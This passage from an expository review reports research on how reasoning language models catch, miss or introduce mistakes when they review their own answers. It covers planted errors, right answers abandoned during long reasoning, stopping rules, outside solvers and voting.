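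On school maths, Gemma-2-9B ignored the planted mistake 94.5 per cent of the time, explicitly corrected it 1.6 per cent of the time and followed it 3.9 per cent of the time. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it ignored 37 per cent of the mistakes, corrected 22 per cent and followed 41 per cent. The correction figures are probably too high, because another model labelled the responses, and two human annotators thought that many of those it labelled as corrections had ignored the mistake. Most of the right answers on school maths therefore involved no review and did not depend on what the written step contained.

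Gemma-2-9B is small, and newer models have replaced it. A model of similar size that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed planted mistakes less often. But a planted mistake may be easier to spot than one that came from the model's own misunderstanding.

*AhaPro* (2026) used Chinese picture puzzles to measure how newer models deal with their own mistakes. It compared the first answer a model clearly prefers during its reasoning with the answer it gives after further checking. Qwen 3.8 Max repaired 23 of 101 wrong first answers and spoiled 6 of 101 right ones, giving a repair rate of about 0.23 and a keep rate of about 0.94. Qwen 3.7 Plus repaired 20 of 203 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash repaired only 3 of 99 wrong answers and spoiled 3 right ones, leaving aside one correction between two nearly identical phrases. On these puzzles, the models left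 most of their mistakes uncorrected, and those mistakes far outnumbered the right answers lost to false alarms.

### Right answers that models abandon

A long chain of thought gives a model many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for such cases in five models answering questions about pictures. They interrupted the reasoning after every line and forced an answer. On a set of questions about diagrams, the models reached a right answer and then finished with a wrong one 4 to 8 per cent of the time. Across all the tests, this happened on 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 24 per cent of open ones. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised the models' accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

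No real stopping rule could achieve this, because choosing when to stop would require knowing the right answer. The measure also counts lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of five interruptions would be right at least once 76 per cent of the time, although its true accuracy was 25 per cent. It would appear to abandon many right answers that it had only guessed. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more such cases in multiple choice than on open questions, and they found the opposite. That is good evidence that guessing does not explain all the cases, but some of the multiple-choice ones may still be luck.

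*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) offers more direct evidence of false alarms. It describes 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from a right answer to a wrong one on competition maths when it had more room to think. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. On one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, suspected that it had counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198. In 16 other cases it drifted into a different approach, and in the remaining 10 its output degenerated.

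These examples show how the loss happens but not how much it matters overall, because the researchers chose them because they ended badly. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) avoided this selection in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* by including every point where a small reasoning model held a right answer, however its reasoning ended. When the model continued from those 379 points, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. Even a perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a larger one.

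Zhou and colleagues also explain why long reasoning can look more harmful than it is. Models finish easy problems quickly, so the chains of reasoning that run to thousands of words are mostly about hard problems, and their accuracy is low. But in the six models they studied, further reasoning left the answers as good as before or better. Zhou and colleagues tested models on written maths, while Caldarella and colleagues used pictures, which may explain some of the difference between their results. For written maths at least, the lower figures seem a safer guide to how much models could gain from better stopping.

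### Deciding when to stop thinking

An ordinary reasoning model has no explicit rule for when to stop. It stops when it generates the text that marks the end of its reasoning, as it learned to do in training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often fail to detect that they have reached a right answer and keep checking it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models produced between 41 and 52 per cent of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer. *DyCon* (2026) finds that right answers typically appear in the first third to half of the reasoning.

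Stopping a model as soon as it has an answer is risky, though. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also forced models to answer at intermediate steps, and found that they changed their answer about three times in each chain of thought and soon changed it back. An early stop could therefore leave a model with an answer it would soon have dropped. Caldarella and colleagues found that common early-stopping methods removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not prevent models from abandoning right answers.

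According to Zhou and colleagues, a stopping rule must compare the probability that the model's present answer is right with the probability that its final answer will be right. If the final answer has a 0.8 probability of being right, the model should continue when the probability for its present answer is 0.7 and stop when it is 0.9. Many proposed detectors estimate only whether the final answer will be right, so they cannot tell these cases apart. The bookkeeper faces the same question when deciding whether another check is worthwhile, but a model's check may run to thousands of words.

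Zhang tried a similar idea on separate reviews, with programs that predict from a model's first answer whether reviewing it will help. On the reading task, reviewing every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81 to 72 per cent, while reviewing only the selected answers raised it to 86. On the causal task, reviewing every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56 to 84 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 56 when the program selected the answers, because the program blocked the helpful reviews. Zhang calls these results exploratory because some of the programs may have been tuned on the questions used to test them.

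### Checkers outside the model

An outside checker can protect right answers from review altogether. If it never rejects a right answer, the keep rate is 1, and after t rounds accuracy is

1 − (1 − repair)^t · (1 − start)

If a model starts with an accuracy of 0.6, revises only its wrong answers and repairs 30 per cent of them in each round, its accuracy rises to 0.72, then 0.804, and approaches 1, provided it has some chance of solving every problem. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, it repaired four of its nine mistakes, raising its score from 191 to 195 out of 200. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, models that were told whether each choice was right kept at least 97 per cent of their right answers, which accounted for much of their improvement.

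Nobody has an answer key for a new problem, and a checker usually tests something narrower than whether the answer is right. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate puzzles and planning problems into a formal language of rules and exceptions. A separate solver program then worked out what followed from those rules. The model reviewed the result and either accepted it or rewrote its translation. Average accuracy rose from 54.6 per cent without revisions to 78.0 per cent with about two revisions per problem. The five models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, both now superseded.

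The solver helped most with mistakes it could report plainly. On three sets of puzzles, the number of translations with faulty syntax fell from 360 to 18. But the number that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127, partly because repairing the syntax exposed other mistakes. The solver draws correct conclusions from the rules it receives, but it cannot check whether those rules describe the puzzle.

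The model still made that judgement and decided when to stop. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5 per cent were wrong, compared with 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the weakest of the five models. Revision lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set of logic problems from 97.5 to 93.8 per cent.

More attempts cannot make up for a checker that accepts wrong answers. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.6, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Each round then has a 0.6 chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 0.04 chance of producing an accepted wrong one. About 94 per cent of accepted answers are therefore right, however many attempts the model makes. Only a better checker or a better model would raise that figure.

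Voting offers some protection without a checker. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) has a model produce and review several answers to the same question, then takes the most common one. If a false alarm spoils a right answer in only one run, the others outvote it. As with von Neumann's machines, voting does not help against mistakes that the runs share, and runs of the same model are likely to share many.

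Even accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a correction. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) describes models that had to revise a text to an exact length and received exact feedback after each attempt. Some began to produce the same text repeatedly. Those repeating themselves by the fourth revision were less likely to reach the required length later, so repetition is a sign that more of the same feedback may not help.
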